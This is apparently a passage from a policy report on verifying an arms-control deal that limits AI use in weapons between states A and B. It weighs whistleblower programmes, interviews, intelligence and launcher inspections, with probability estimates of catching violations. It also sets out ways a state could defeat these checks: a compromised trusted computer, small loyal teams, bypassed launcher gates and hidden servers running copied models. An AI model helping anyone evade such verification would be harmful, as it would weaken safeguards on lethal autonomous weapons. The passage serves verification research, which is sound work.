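Some layers also depend on each other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes its network device as a source of raw evidence, which inspectors must analyse by other means to decide whether the work was correct and allowed. Network taps and power sensors may both need a trusted computer to re-run samples of the declared work. If A secretly controlled that computer, A could defeat both the taps and the sensors.

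The machine layers have a more serious weakness in verifying limits on use. None of them can recognise a forbidden request that an officer sends to the declared model on a declared chip, so combining all three still gives no chance of detecting it. Layers that depend on people can detect it, because the officer knows what the request was for.

### What people can reveal

A whistleblower programme gives employees a safe way to report violations. Baker and colleagues suggest that staff should be able to see some of what their employer has told inspectors, because they can't contradict a declaration they haven't read. Staff would also meet inspectors regularly in person, so that a government could not just block their messages. The programme could offer anonymity and financial rewards. To protect other secrets, employees would report only on agreed subjects. In A's case, a technician might answer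 one question: "Do you know of any weapon that can fire on a model's output before an officer approves?"

Large projects involve many potential whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts exclude most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. For a team of ten, it would be 10 per cent. If A chose the ten for their loyalty and each person's chance of reporting fell to 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one report would be 1 per cent.

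Baker and colleagues doubt that checks that rely on staff would reliably catch small deployments. Training a leading model takes hundreds of people, but a handful can connect a finished one to a weapon. They also warn that automation may leave fewer people who know about even a large project. They suggest that AI systems that do engineering work could be trained to report violations, though the humans in charge might remove that training.

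Reporting violations is riskier for soldiers than for company employees. A technician who told B's inspectors about a launcher could face a treason charge, unless A had changed its secrecy laws. The draft treaty mentioned above would protect whistleblowers and raises the possibility of a further agreement to treat them as victims of persecution, which could help them get asylum. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that leaders should encourage reporting at every level of command, but a government that intends to cheat would be unlikely to encourage it sincerely. B would also have to consider whether an informant was lying for the reward.

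Interviews can reveal a violation that nobody wants to report. Inspectors could question officers separately about an ordinary shift: how many targets they approved, what was on the screen, and what happened when they said no. If an officer can't remember ever refusing a target, inspectors have evidence that chips can't provide. Staff can rehearse their answers, but keeping the details of an invented routine consistent is difficult for 50 people, though much easier for five. Baker and colleagues note that reliable lie detectors would help, but don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

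Researchers disagree about how well whistleblower programmes and interviews would work. Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective for a wide range of claims, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. The disagreement probably matters less for detecting secret training projects, because these need large teams, than for verifying A and B's promise. Both groups agree that such programmes have precedents and could start without new hardware.

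B's intelligence agencies can recruit a spy, intercept the traffic between a command post and a launcher, or break into a network without A's permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies instead of its own inspectors, according to Baker and colleagues. Arms control treaties since the 1970s have also forbidden each side to interfere with the other's satellites and similar means of monitoring, but they don't protect spies.

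In Iraq, a human source revealed what satellites and inspectors had missed, but only because of an event nobody could have planned for. For years after the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme and parts of its nuclear programme. Coe and Vaynman write that these came to light only when Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. Later, despite an absence of evidence, American agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons, mostly because it had hidden them so well before. That conclusion was wrong, and it helped to start a war.

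Intelligence is also awkward to use in public. If B reveals an intercepted message, A will change its codes, and B may lose the source it would have used to detect the next violation. But other governments have to take B's word for the violation unless it shares the evidence.

The three staff-based layers are not fully independent, because a small, loyal and closely watched team can defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and human spies together. Intercepted messages give B a partly separate chance of detecting a violation, since even loyal officers have to communicate. Combining the staff-based layers with chip security features helps more, because A would need engineers to sabotage those features, and one of Baker and colleagues' interviewees said that many people at a manufacturer would normally know about a change to a chip's design.

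### What B would probably find

Suppose that A has accepted most of what B could ask for: gates on its 200 large missile launchers, sealed records of attacks, interviews, a whistleblower programme, and inspections of ten launchers a month, which B chooses at random. The table gives rough judgements about A's main options for cheating:

| Violation | Best chance of detection | Would B find it? | How soon? |
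|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing the gate on ten large launchers | Inspections and technicians | Probably | Within about six months |
| Bypassing the gate on one launcher | The same | Eventually, if A leaves the bypass in place | An even chance after 14 months |
| Letting the civilian chips direct thousands of small drones | Whistleblowers and intelligence | Quite possibly, because many people would know | Months or years |
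| Running a copied model on one hidden server with a team of ten | Intelligence | Probably not | After an attack, if ever |
| Having officers approve every target without looking | Interviews and sealed records | Probably, if the practice is widespread | At the next interviews, or after B questions an attack |

The times for the launchers are calculated from the sampling. If ten of the 200 have a bypass, each month's inspections have a 41 per cent chance of including at least one, rising to about 96 per cent over six months. If only one has a bypass, the monthly chance is 5 per cent. These figures assume that inspectors can recognise a bypass and that A can't remove it before they arrive.

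Detection can also come too late. Daley observes that a system which finds a forbidden model only after somebody has trained and copied it provides information but no warning. A is even better placed to cheat, because its engineers might need only an hour to connect a cable. It could keep the agreement for years, pass every inspection, and then break the agreement on the day a war starts.

A would be taking a risk, though, if it let a model fire missiles in a real war without ever having practised. Realistic exercises would take weeks and involve launch crews, technicians and radio traffic, so B would probably have its best chance of discovering the plan while A was rehearsing it.
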